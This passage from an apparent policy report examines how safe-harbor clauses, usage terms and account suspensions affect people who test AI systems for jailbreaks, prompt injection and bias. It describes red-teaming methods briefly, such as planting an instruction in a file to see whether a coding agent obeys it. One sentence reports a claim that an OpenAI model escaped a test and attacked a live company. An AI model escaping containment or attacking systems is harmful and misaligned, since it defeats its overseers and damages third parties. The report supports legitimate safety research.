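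The forum estimate shouldn't be used to predict how many vulnerability reports a vendor loses. A forum user can discuss an attack under a false name without testing anyone's product. A researcher who reports a flaw usually tells the company who she is and admits that she has tested its system, so she has more to fear. But she may also know the law better than a beginner on a forum. The number of missing reports is also a poor measure of the harm, because one withheld flaw in a widely used product could matter more than hundreds of forum threads.

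### People who test AI systems

No published study appears to have measured how often legal fear stops people from testing AI systems or reporting what they find. The only evidence is testimony, mostly from researchers who have asked AI companies for legal protection. Their accounts show that the fear exists, but these researchers have a reason to emphasize the harms of policies they want changed. The testimony is also unlikely to include people who quietly moved to another subject.

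Of the legal fears that discourage researchers from testing ordinary software, the fear of breaking a contract probably applies most directly to AI systems. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* describes another study, for which the Center for Democracy & Technology interviewed twenty security researchers. According to Gizmodo, some researchers avoided any product that required accepting terms of service because they believed that breaking the terms could lead to prosecution. A researcher who follows that rule could test a model she downloads under a permissive license, but hardly any commercial chatbots or hosted agents.

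Anti-hacking law may matter less for some AI research, because typing a jailbreak into one's own account looks much less like breaking into a computer than searching a company's servers for vulnerabilities does. Testing an agent can look more like a break-in, especially if the agent has access to other people's data or services. Researchers who study how a chatbot treats children may have to give a false age to open an account, which raises the question of fraud.

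The finding about newcomers is especially concerning for AI because almost anyone can come across a jailbreak or a dangerous answer without security training. Many potential reporters will therefore never have dealt with a vendor or a lawyer. If they react as the newcomers on the forums did, threatening language will deter them more than it does professional bug hunters.

The permission study is probably out of date for the large AI labs, whose bounty programs now give researchers standing permission for at least some tests. It is more relevant to AI vendors with no reporting channel. A researcher who wants permission from one of these companies has to write to a stranger, as the four researchers did in 2017, and may well get no answer if they are independent.

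A survey of AI testers could avoid the ambiguity of the NTIA question by asking each person about the last flaw they found in an AI system, whether they reported it, and to whom. Those who didn't report it would be asked whether they would have done so with a guarantee that nobody would sue them or close their account. The answers would still depend on memory and honesty, but they would separate the researchers who hesitated from those who stayed silent. To reach people whom fear had already driven away, the survey would have to recruit from AI users in general, not just people who have reported flaws.

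## Safe harbor: promises not to take legal action

A researcher can lose the protection of a safe harbor by making a mistake about scope. HiddenLayer sells security software for AI systems. Its *Responsible disclosure policy* lists two web domains and two products that researchers may test. The company promises to treat research under the policy as authorized, but warns that testing outside the list "is considered unauthorized".

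Suppose a researcher is testing one of the listed products, and it fetches a file from a server that isn't on the list. She sends that server a few test requests before she notices. HiddenLayer promises not to sue over "accidental, good-faith violations of this policy", which seems to cover her mistake. But the rest of the wording makes her protection doubtful:

- The promise applies to research done "according to this policy", and testing an unlisted server is not. A promise to forgive violations would be pointless if it covered only people who had committed none, so a court would probably read it generously, but she might have to go to court to find out.
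- The promise covers only what was "reasonably necessary" for the research, and it is hard to argue that she needed to test the wrong server.
- Even if HiddenLayer forgives her, it has still called the testing unauthorized, and a prosecutor could quote that.

Much of HiddenLayer's clause matches *Safe Harbor*, a free template on disclose.io's website, but the template has no "reasonably necessary" limit. HiddenLayer also requires researchers to report a finding within "[twenty-four (24) hours]". The square brackets are in the published policy, apparently left over from an unfinished form. A researcher who finds a flaw on Saturday and reports it on Monday has broken this rule, and their protection depends on whether HiddenLayer considers the delay an accidental violation.

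Mistakes about scope are especially likely with agents, which are built to connect to other services. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of Protect AI, another AI security company, excludes "connected services" from the testing it authorizes. A vendor could protect careful researchers by adding a sentence such as "If you test one of our systems outside this scope by honest mistake, we will treat the testing as authorized until you notice or we tell you." This would cover only the vendor's own systems, because a vendor can't give permission to test anyone else's.

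### What each promise can do

Vendors often write a safe harbor as a single paragraph, but the paragraph can contain up to four promises, each with its own limits.

The vendor can authorize the testing. Anti-hacking laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act punish access without authorization, so the owner's permission removes a central element of the offense. Authorization therefore helps protect the researcher even from prosecutors and other outsiders who made no promise. But if a coding agent runs on another company's model and opens files in a customer's storage account, the agent's maker can't give permission on behalf of that company or the customer. Permission also doesn't help when the law prohibits something regardless of authorization. For example, a company can't authorize a tester to possess sexual images of children, even if its own image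 generator produced them.

A vendor can give up its own legal claims against researchers, but this does not stop anyone else from suing. A vendor that keeps its claims could authorize testing under anti-hacking law and still sue for breach of its usage terms. If it only promises not to sue, a researcher who ignores a term is still in breach, and the vendor might cite the breach as a reason to close her account. Waiving the term avoids this because ignoring it is then not a breach.

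The vendor can offer to help if a third party sues the researcher, usually by confirming that she followed the vendor's rules. This evidence might persuade the third party to drop the case, but it doesn't pay for a lawyer or cover any damages.

Finally, the vendor can promise not to refer the researcher to the police. The students who reported flaws to FreeHour needed this promise more than a promise not to sue, because the company told the police. The promise can't prevent an investigation that somebody else starts, and a court may still order the vendor to hand over its records.

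The earlier model of the decision to report can show how much these limits matter. In that example, the researcher faced a 1% chance of legal trouble that would cost her $50,000. Suppose the 1% consists of a 0.7% chance of trouble from the vendor, 0.2% from another company and 0.1% from a prosecutor acting independently. The vendor now promises not to sue her or refer her to the police, and she puts the chance that it will keep its word at *k*. The remaining chance of legal trouble is

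*q = 0.7% × (1 − k) + 0.3%*

If she trusts the vendor completely, *q* falls to 0.3% and her expected legal cost falls from $500 to $150. If she thinks the vendor is as likely to break its promise as to keep it, *q* is 0.65%, just above the 0.6% at which she breaks even, so she stays silent. The promise changes her decision only if she thinks the chance that the vendor will keep it, *k*, is above about 57%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a clause that leaves the vendor free to change its mind may have little effect.

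### Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub

GitHub, which sells a coding agent, publishes its safe harbor on a separate legal page that contains all four promises. Anthropic makes a much shorter promise in its bounty rules of May 2026. The table compares both with HiddenLayer's clause.

| Promise | HiddenLayer | Anthropic | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorizes the testing | Yes, within scope | Not stated | Yes, under US anti-hacking and copyright law |
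| Gives up its own claims | Yes, and exempts research from conflicting usage terms | Promises no legal action, but doesn't waive its usage terms | Yes, and waives conflicting site policies |
| Helps if a third party sues | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, by making known that she complied |
| Won't refer her to the police | Unclear: it won't "support" legal action | Unclear | Yes |

Anthropic's promise is hard to interpret because it packs several conditions into two sentences:

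| Phrase | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "in our sole determination" | Anthropic decides whether she qualifies |
| "a good-faith effort" | She need not follow every rule perfectly |
| "research and disclose vulnerabilities" | Tests for jailbreaks or biased answers may not qualify |
| "will not pursue any legal action" | Anthropic won't sue, but might still contact the police |
| "subject to Anthropic's compliance with applicable laws" | Anthropic can still obey a court order or a legal duty to report |
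| "must be unconditional" | She can't make her report depend on payment |

The phrase "good-faith effort" is more lenient than HiddenLayer's treatment of scope, because a researcher who strays onto the wrong server has still tried to comply. Anthropic has probably given some implied permission by inviting people to test its systems. But explicit authorization would be more useful to a researcher sued by a third party, since she wouldn't have to argue about what the invitation implied.

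OpenAI encourages "responsible vulnerability research and disclosure" on its main security page, but the page contains no safe harbor and refers readers to the bounty program for detailed rules. When the program opened, OpenAI said it would deny safe harbor to anyone who used extortion or threats, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). A researcher who reads only the security page won't learn that the program has included a safe harbor. She may be the kind of person who needs one, such as a programmer who has come across a flaw and has never heard of bounty platforms.

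GitHub's clause is the most useful of these for research on agents, partly because it covers reports that affect another company. GitHub may share the technical content with that company, but only after telling the researcher and getting the company's written commitment not to sue her or contact the police over the report. It won't share her name without her written permission. If a third party takes legal action against her anyway, GitHub will make it known that she complied with its policy. It won't defend or indemnify her, so she would have to pay her own lawyer and any damages.

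### Good faith

Nearly every safe harbor requires researchers to act in good faith. HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard clause for ordinary software, defines good faith as accessing a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, avoiding harm to individuals and the public, and using the findings primarily to make that kind of system or its users safer. The US Justice Department uses nearly the same definition in its charging policy.

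The word "solely" in a safe harbor clause is a problem because few researchers have only one purpose. Many also want to earn a bounty or finish a thesis. Anthropic similarly expects researchers to test for the "sole purpose" of finding a potential vulnerability and reporting it to the company. Anthropic can't mean this literally, because it would exclude anyone who hopes for the bounty that Anthropic offers. An academic who plans to publish has less reason to feel reassured, because the clause doesn't specify which other purposes are acceptable.

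A researcher's methods are much easier to judge than her motives. Anyone can check whether she used her own account, stopped once she had proved the flaw, deleted other people's data and reported promptly. A vendor could define good faith by those actions and consider motive only where a researcher clearly meant to cause harm.

A rule against threats also needs to define them, because a company may otherwise take a routine publication deadline for a threat, as FreeHour did. Anthropic denies its safe harbor to anyone who makes threats, but its rules specifically prohibit threatening to disclose a flaw "in an irresponsible manner", so announcing a reasonable date is probably safe. A policy could state explicitly that a researcher may ask about a reward or name a publication date.

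Vendors also differ on whether good faith excuses a broken rule. GitHub promises not to act against "accidental or good faith violations" of its policy. LangChain makes software that many developers use to build agents, and the safe harbor in its *Responsible Disclosure* begins with research "conducted in good faith and in accordance with this policy". The "and" seems to exclude a researcher who means well but breaks a rule.

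### Compliance with all applicable laws

HiddenLayer, Anthropic and GitHub all tell researchers to comply with applicable laws, since no company wants to appear to permit crime. But this condition can be circular. Under anti-hacking law, whether testing is legal depends on whether the vendor authorized it. If the vendor protects only legal testing, the researcher can't learn from the policy whether her testing is legal under the law she is most worried about.

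GitHub avoids most of this problem by declaring that it considers research authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar laws if the research is consistent with its policy. A researcher can then read "comply with all laws" as a reference to other laws, such as privacy laws. Anthropic's rules contain no such declaration, and they require her to comply "at all times" with federal, state and local law in connection with her research. She can't be certain that she is complying without a lawyer, particularly if she lives in one country and the servers are in another.

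A researcher could also lose legal protection for her work because of a minor, largely unrelated violation. Suppose she records a support call without the consent her state requires, and later reports a serious flaw in an agent. On a strict reading, the vendor could sue her over her work on the flaw because of the recording. Vendors are unlikely to do this, but the wording permits it. A narrower clause would withdraw protection only for the unlawful act and leave the rest of her research covered.

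### Who decides

Anthropic's safe harbor depends on its "sole determination", so Anthropic can decide whether any researcher qualifies, including one who has followed every rule. However, it promises to "generally presume" good faith when a researcher abides by the policy. GitHub also reserves a "sole right" of judgment, but only over whether a violation was accidental or in good faith. A researcher who breaks no rules doesn't depend on that judgment, because GitHub already considers her research authorized.

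This discretion may have legal limits. US courts often require a party with discretion under a contract to use it honestly, and a researcher who relied on a published promise might be able to enforce it. But she would have to make these arguments after the company had acted against her, and a safe harbor is mainly meant to prevent such disputes.

HackerOne advises companies never to remove a safe harbor retroactively. It also recommends that they try to agree with the researcher on what counts as good faith, rather than decide alone, and look to best practices and standards if they can't agree. Relying on standards is sensible for ordinary software, where most security professionals would agree that deleting a customer's database goes too far. AI testers have fewer settled practices to appeal to, and may disagree, for example, about how many dangerous answers a researcher needs to collect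 to prove that a safeguard fails.

GitHub considers whether a researcher asked before doing something doubtful, which gives her some control over the outcome. But getting permission takes time, and Gamero-Garrido and colleagues found that many companies never answer such requests. A vendor that tells researchers to ask first should also commit to replying within a stated number of days.

### Tests for bias and harmful output

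A safe harbor written for software may not cover a researcher who studies a model's outputs. Suppose she gives a hiring assistant pairs of résumés that differ only in the name and finds that it ranks those with women's names lower. She has used the product as any customer could. HackerOne's software clause protects the search for a "security flaw or vulnerability", and a biased ranking is probably neither. If the vendor's usage terms forbid automated testing, she may be in breach of contract and have no safe harbor.

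The same gap affects jailbreaks. Anthropic invites jailbreak reports by email, but its safe harbor refers only to vulnerabilities. A researcher who accepts the invitation may well be safe from legal action in practice, but the wording leaves this unclear. Anthropic could clarify it by adding one sentence: "Our safe harbor also covers the safety issues that we ask you to email us about."

Industry analyst Rob Enderle told MSSP Alert, in *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*, that traditional frameworks assume "a bug is a bug", while an AI flaw might be an unintended bias or a way around a safety feature. The researcher with the résumés also needs different protection, mainly the vendor's waiver of the usage terms that forbid her tests. Authorization under anti-hacking law matters little to her because she never broke into a system.

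The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that AI companies commit to not taking legal action against researchers and not closing their accounts. Both commitments would cover research into any flaw in a system, including every kind of output that a company's terms currently prohibit. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, point out that Congress has encouraged companies to protect security research but has not done the same for AI safety research. In early 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* concluded that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

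### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

HackerOne (2026) launched a standard clause for AI research on January 20, 2026, which its customers can adopt alongside the software clause or without it. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* contains all four promises. The adopting company considers good-faith AI research authorized, exempts it from usage terms that would interfere, won't sue or report the researcher, and will make her good faith known if somebody else takes legal action. The differences from the software clause are mostly in the details:

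| | Software clause | AI clause |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | "accessing a computer" | "accessing or using an AI system" |
| What she may look for | A security flaw or vulnerability | A "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" |
| Purpose | "solely" testing, investigation or correction | The same purposes plus evaluation, without "solely" |
| Main condition | A good-faith effort to follow the program's guidelines | Research "reported to us while this program is active" |
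| Usage terms | Waives restrictions that conflict | Exempts research from them "on a limited basis" |
| Help if others take legal action | Promised | Promised if she asks and the company has the information |

The AI clause would help the researcher with the résumés. She is "using" a system rather than breaking into it, and a biased ranking is an "unintended outcome". She can also plan a paper without worrying about the word "solely". But her results must mainly serve to make the system, or the people who use it, safer or more secure, and the hiring assistant's user is the employer, not the job applicants. A company would probably accept that fairer rankings make the system safer, but mentioning the people whom the system *affects* would have removed the doubt.

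The reporting condition is a more serious weakness. A researcher who tests the assistant for a week and finds no bias may have nothing to report, yet she has broken the same usage terms as someone who found a problem. In its guidance to companies, HackerOne itself recommends that a safe harbor apply by default, because tying it to terms accepted at submission leaves it unclear whether earlier research is protected. The AI clause would be better if it protected all good-faith testing and kept the request to report flaws separate.

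The clause also lists conduct that "may be inconsistent" with good faith: withholding findings unless the company pays, causing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying an AI system to build a competing product. Researchers can still ask about a bounty or reverse engineer a system to find a flaw. Unlike Anthropic's policy, HackerOne's clause does not give the company the sole right to decide who qualifies. HackerOne advises companies against deciding alone or withdrawing protection later, but this advice is in its guidance, not the clause, so a researcher can't be sure that a company adopting the clause has agreed to it.

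Adopting the clause doesn't change a program's scope, which still depends on the systems the company lists. If a researcher gets a harmful answer from a listed chatbot, she is probably still protected even if the company doesn't accept reports of such answers, because the chatbot itself is in scope. The clause doesn't cover other companies' AI systems, so the maker of an agent built on a large lab's model can't waive the lab's usage terms for people who test the agent. An adopting company gives up only its own claims, and a customer harmed by the testing could still sue. Enderle went further than the text in suggesting that security firms that follow the framework would avoid much of the liability if something goes wrong.

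No company seems to have announced adopting the AI clause. HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the clause, whereas it quoted GitLab, a software company, as an adopter when it introduced the software clause in 2022. Companies that adopt either clause display a badge on their program page, so researchers can check before they start. New programs get the software clause by default but must choose the AI clause, so many of them may protect researchers who search for stolen passwords but not those who search for bias.

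HackerOne listed Anthropic among its customers when it announced the AI clause, but on May 7, 2026, HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty program showed neither the AI clause nor the software clause. The unpaid program that Anthropic closed that day had the software clause, so researchers may have lost an explicit authorization and a waiver of usage terms in the merger. The old program's page was also inconsistent, because it combined HackerOne's clause, which simply authorizes good-faith research, with Anthropic's own, which lets Anthropic alone decide who qualifies. Companies that adopt a standard clause should delete their old one, as HackerOne expected in 2022.

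### The laws and official policies behind the wording

Vendors make these promises partly because the law doesn't fully protect researchers. The US Justice Department announced in May 2022 that federal prosecutors should decline to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. It also said that violating a website's terms of service does not by itself justify charges. This policy reduces the risk of federal prosecution, but it is guidance rather than law, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors, and companies can still sue researchers under the same act.

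The policy also defines research in terms of security flaws. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy has given security researchers clarity but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department how the policy applies to AI and, without further guidance, wrote its own clause. The uncertainty matters most to people who test agents that can open files or run commands on other people's systems.

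Copyright law has a similar gap. Every three years, the US Copyright Office recommends exemptions from the DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research. In 2024, researchers and their supporters asked for another to cover research into bias and other harmful behavior in generative AI. HackerOne notes that the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee also urged the office to extend the security exemption to AI safety. That October, the office recommended against a new exemption, and the Librarian of Congress followed that advice. The office found that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' terms and account bans, not from the ban on breaking locks.

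That reasoning partly helps researchers, since it implies that much AI testing involves no digital lock and needs no exemption. It also means that a DMCA exemption wouldn't remove the restrictions in companies' usage terms. The current exemptions run until October 2027, and supporters can make their case again in the next rulemaking. Meanwhile, a vendor can waive its own DMCA claims, as GitHub does.

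In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime and contains no defense for good-faith research. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was working on a defense for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities and meet certain safeguards. Researchers can't rely on it until it is in force, so for now a vendor's explicit authorization is especially valuable to UK testers. If Parliament limits the defense to vulnerabilities, it might not cover tests for bias.

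The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies with the most advanced models to give independent evaluators access to them. Signatories commit not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing the models or publishing what they find. The evaluators must meet conditions in return. For example, they may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. Disclosure on an agreed schedule doesn't count as a threat.

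This commitment is broader than most vendors' safe harbors because it covers evaluation generally, not just vulnerabilities. But it protects evaluators who have gone through a company's access process, so a programmer who happens to notice a flaw in a coding agent can't count on it. The code is also voluntary, and although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the act's rules for these models in August 2026. A signatory that sued an evaluator would therefore risk regulatory trouble as well as bad publicity.

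### Keeping bad actors out

Companies worry that a broad promise will protect people who mean harm. Someone caught trying to get weapon instructions from a chatbot could claim to have been testing its safeguards. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* includes the same concern in its economic model.

Supporters of safe harbors usually respond to concerns about abuse by saying that a company can attach conditions. The Knight First Amendment Institute would protect only research that follows well-established practices for disclosing vulnerabilities, and HackerOne excludes extortion and the theft of sensitive data. A company can check afterwards whether someone met most of these conditions. Someone who steals customers' files and keeps them has broken the conditions even if he calls himself a researcher, and someone who finds a working attack but never reports it has a weak claim to be one.

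Conditions on a safe harbor work less well when the harm comes from what the person learns. Someone could get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, keep the answer, and then report the jailbreak as cover. He would satisfy any rule that requires reporting. But a promise not to sue gives him little, since the threat of a civil suit is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack. Prosecutors can still charge him, because the company's promise doesn't bind them. The company can also limit the most dangerous tests to people it has vetted and keep its general safe harbor open to everyone else.

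Companies also use discretion to deal with cases that nobody foresaw. They have a fair point, since no list of exclusions can be complete. But a company can keep some flexibility without making itself the only judge. A clause for the imaginary coding agent might read:

"We authorize good-faith testing of our agent for any flaw, including biased or harmful output. We waive any usage terms that forbid such testing, and we will not sue you or report you to the police for it. You lose this protection if you keep other people's data, use what you find to cause harm, or demand money for your silence. If we think you have done any of these things, we will give you our reasons in writing and ask an independent coordinator to decide before we act."

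The last sentence would be expensive to honor if disputes were common. A company would also need an exception for emergencies, such as an attack in progress, and a coordinator willing to make such decisions. But a researcher who followed the rules would no longer have to guess how a company she may never have dealt with would use its discretion.

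## Usage terms and the risk of losing an account

A vendor that promises not to sue a researcher can still close her account. Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026, for instance, rule out legal action against researchers who qualify, but don't mention accounts. A vendor is probably more likely to punish people who test hosted AI by closing their accounts than by suing them, because it can close an account in seconds without a lawyer or a judge.

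A researcher can feed broken files to a text editor on her own computer for months, and its maker will learn nothing until she reports a flaw. A hosted model, however, runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor receives every test as she runs it. Even a coding agent installed on her machine usually sends her prompts and parts of her files to a hosted model. If she plants a sentence in a file to see whether the agent follows it, the vendor's monitoring may flag the test as an attack before she knows whether she has anything to report.

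In the earlier model of the decision to report, a search for flaws was worth $20 to the researcher on average. Suppose that losing her account would cost her $3,000 in prepaid credit and delayed work. A 1% chance of suspension then costs her $30 on average, so she is better off not testing, and a promise not to sue doesn't change that. Careful testing also raises the risk because it takes more attempts. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of triggering a flag, ten attempts have an 18% chance of triggering at least one, and fifty attempts have a 64% chance. A researcher who wants to be sure of meeting OpenAI's 50% threshold for prompt injection has to make more attempts and so take more of this risk.

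### Terms that forbid what a bounty invites

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include the company's usage policy, so breaking the policy is a breach of contract, the legal risk that researchers mention most. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such terms. It forbids users to bypass guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic", for example by "jailbreaking or prompt injection". Yet in its bounty rules, Anthropic counts ways around Claude Code's permission prompt as vulnerabilities and asks for reports of jailbreaks by email.

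A researcher could argue that the bounty program is the prior authorization. That argument is fairly strong for Claude Code but weaker for jailbreaks, which the program excludes. Anthropic asks people to email if they "encounter" a jailbreak, a word that fits chance discovery better than deliberate attempts. The usage policy exempts security research within an authorized bounty program, but only from its section on breaking into computer systems. The ban on jailbreaking is in a different section, on abuse of Anthropic's platform, which has no such exemption.

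OpenAI's usage terms and its safety bounty conflict in a similar way. The bounty accepts reports of ways to evade "account restrictions/suspensions/bans", and it is hard to test for such a flaw without behaving like a banned user. According to an OpenAI help page, the company's disclosure policy explains how to request authorization for testing, but the policy page contains no such explanation.

| Vendor | Usage terms | Disclosure policy | Which prevails |
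|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ban "jailbreaking or prompt injection" without prior authorization | Covers flaws in Claude Code and welcomes emailed reports of jailbreaks | Not stated in the bounty rules |
| OpenAI | European terms ban bypassing safeguards | Pays for prompt injection against agents, but not for jailbreaks | Not stated in the safety bounty's announcement |
| GitHub | Site policies may restrict research | Invites research that follows its rules | The disclosure policy, because GitHub waives site policies that conflict with it |

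If a dispute reached court, the disclosure policy's specific invitation would probably count for more than the usage terms' general ban. But a company can suspend an account long before then, and the staff and software that enforce the usage terms may not take the disclosure policy into account. Putting the permission in the usage terms themselves would therefore help. The AI company Cohere did this in early 2024, when its usage policy allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" as long as the tester reported any harmful output to the company.

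Researchers who reach a model through an intermediary have a second set of terms to follow. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one account. Its *Red Teaming* policy requires prior approval for jailbreaking or prompt injection, and lets researchers know whom to ask. It warns that people who test without approval may be banned by a model's provider or from the whole platform. A researcher who tests one model without approval could lose access to every model on the service.

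### The 2024 proposal and open letter

In March 2024, the Knight First Amendment Institute announced an open letter that asked AI companies to protect independent testers. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed it. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter's two requests, for a legal safe harbor and for "more equitable access". Under the second, independent reviewers would assess researchers' applications, to protect those who follow the rules from "counterproductive account suspensions".

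The accompanying paper, by Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 co-authors, describes two kinds of safe harbor. The legal safe harbor consists of waivers and promises like those in the previous section. Under the *technical safe harbor*, which protects accounts, a company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts for good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy, and would reinstate any accounts it had penalized wrongly. It would also promise not to restrict research merely because the results might harm its interests.

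Longpre and his co-authors propose two ways to tell researchers from attackers. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers before they start and take responsibility for any misuse by the people they approve. The University of Michigan set a precedent in social media research by acting as the intermediary for access to Meta's user data. Alternatively, a company could suspend accounts first and let researchers appeal afterwards, ideally to an independent reviewer.

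The paper also sketches a combination of the two:

1. The researcher registers her name, institution, account key, timetable, and the banned topics she plans to test.
2. If the company's monitoring flags her account, the company looks for a registration. If it finds none, it may suspend her.
3. If she has registered, the company checks that she belongs to a recognized institution, that the flagged prompts fit her plan, and that she hasn't broken the disclosure policy.
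4. If the company still suspends her, she can appeal and gets a decision within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

The paper compared seven companies and found an appeals process at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. The researchers also emailed OpenAI to ask whether its usage policy made exceptions for research, but got no reply.

Some policies have changed since. In late January 2024, before the letter came out, OpenAI read a draft of the paper and then extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the paper described the scope of these terms as unclear. The paper found no appeals process at Anthropic, but the company's *Safeguards* help pages now cover warnings, appeals and exceptions to the usage policy. Its November 2026 usage policy also adds warnings to the possible penalties, which previously began with throttling,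 or slowing a user's access.

Other requests remain unmet. The paper's most important condition for a legal safe harbor was that companies should not be the sole judges of good faith, but Anthropic still reserves that judgment for itself. Klyman and colleagues reported in June 2024 that several companies had indicated they would change nothing until a government compelled them. How much the letter contributed to the changes is hard to know, since companies had other reasons to add appeals as their user numbers grew.

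### Documented suspensions

The best-documented suspension for testing an AI product involves the image generator Midjourney. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the 2024 paper, investigated what he and the scientist Gary Marcus called the product's "visual plagiarism problem". According to the paper, Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or justification. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and the company's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. This is Southen's first-hand account, and the paper gives no explanation from Midjourney.

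Longpre and his co-authors also say they know of suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but they withhold the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. Their claim is credible, since many of the co-authors work in the field, but nobody else can check how many researchers the companies suspended or why. Stanford HAI wrote in a 2025 brief that AI companies often block safety research, in some cases by suspending researchers who report flaws. Several of the same people wrote the brief, so it isn't independent confirmation.

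In a better-explained case, a security researcher known as log4j used OpenAI's tools to reverse engineer his Samsung television, which means working out how its software functions from the finished product. On October 23, 2026, OpenAI closed his account for "cyber abuse", and he lost about $500 in credit. Eleven days later, he posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored it. The fullest report, which reproduces the screenshot, is *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

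Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, collected complaints from other users who had received warnings or restrictions after similar work. He concluded that AI companies were protecting other big corporations. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, said instead that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". The restored account fits Gogineni's explanation better, at least for OpenAI. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, also found no formal ban on reverse engineering at OpenAI or Anthropic.

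Some of these complaints concern blocked requests, which are much less serious than suspensions because the user keeps her account. Cornelißen explains that when Anthropic's filters flag a request to certain new models as a cybersecurity matter, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The session stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back, so a researcher who overlooks the switch may name the wrong model when reporting a flaw.

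In December 2025, Reddit closed a forum for sharing ChatGPT jailbreaks, citing its rule against interfering with the site. Some users suspected that Reddit was protecting its data deals with companies such as OpenAI, but PiunikaWeb (2025) presents this only as speculation.

Anthropic's own figures on account bans cover all users, so they don't show how many researchers lost accounts or got them back. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and granted 42,000 of them. The article treats the low success rate, about 11%, as evidence that appeals are nearly useless, but the rate would also be low if most of the bans were correct. Users appealed only about 3.5% of the bans. Those who didn't appeal could be spammers who knew they would lose or honest users who gave up.

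### Why researchers look like attackers

A researcher who plans to report a jailbreak may type exactly the same prompt as an attacker who plans to use it, and the vendor can't tell them apart when the prompt arrives. In Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, security expert Katie Moussouris similarly criticized the US government for overlooking "how defense looks a lot like offense in cybersecurity". The security training company SANS says on its course page *SEC536* that AI guardrails even stopped defenders who were cleaning up after an OpenAI model had escaped from a test and attacked a live company.

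A job in research doesn't prove that someone's purpose is harmless, which is the problem behind Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. If a model gives dangerous instructions to the wrong person, that person will still have them after the account is closed.

A company can check after the fact whether someone met the conditions of a legal safe harbor, but it has to decide within seconds or minutes whether to let an account send the next prompt. Klyman and colleagues go too far when they write that "safety testing does not entail additional safety risks", because someone posing as a researcher gets more attempts if the company hesitates to close the account. The 2024 paper is more careful and calls for empirical work on this trade-off.

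A more lenient filter is a poor solution, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a vendor's filter flags 950 attackers and 50 researchers in a month, and their prompts look alike. If the vendor relaxes the filter so that it no longer flags half of these accounts, it spares 25 researchers and 475 attackers. If the vendor instead keeps the strict filter but exempts anyone who registered in advance, it might spare 30 researchers and only 10 attackers. The exemption works better because registration helps the vendor distinguish researchers from attackers whose prompts look the same.

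### Research accounts, registration and appeals

Several AI companies have offered researcher access programs, which give approved people subsidized use or deeper access to a model. The 2024 paper found that these programs often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected, and that many researchers believed knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Klyman and colleagues wrote that much published AI safety research comes from groups with direct connections to the companies they assess. These programs may therefore give the most help to the people who were least likely to lose their accounts.

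Anthropic now runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which give approved users "adjusted safeguards". The programs suit people who use Claude to study computer systems or diseases and keep running into its filters. They are less useful to a researcher who wants to know whether the filters work, because she has to test the ones that ordinary users and attackers face. She needs a normal account that the vendor won't close because of her tests.

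Advance registration could let a company recognize researchers' tests without changing the product. Anthropic's bounty rules already contain a simple version, since participants must open test accounts with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne name to their requests. But the rules don't promise to protect accounts identified this way, and the program excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic could extend the system to jailbreak research and promise that an employee will review any identified account before closing it, except in an emergency.

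Registration would still leave some people out. Under the 2024 sketch, a researcher must belong to a recognized institution, so Southen, who is listed in the paper without an affiliation, might not have qualified. Journalists and hobbyists would have the same difficulty. A programmer who finds a flaw in her coding agent by chance has no study to register, although a vendor could let her register within a few days of the first surprising result. Some researchers would also not want to tell a company what they are looking for, especially if they study copyright or bias and suspect that the company will prepare its answers. Vetting by a university or nonprofit would keep their plans more private, but would exclude anyone without an organization to sponsor them.

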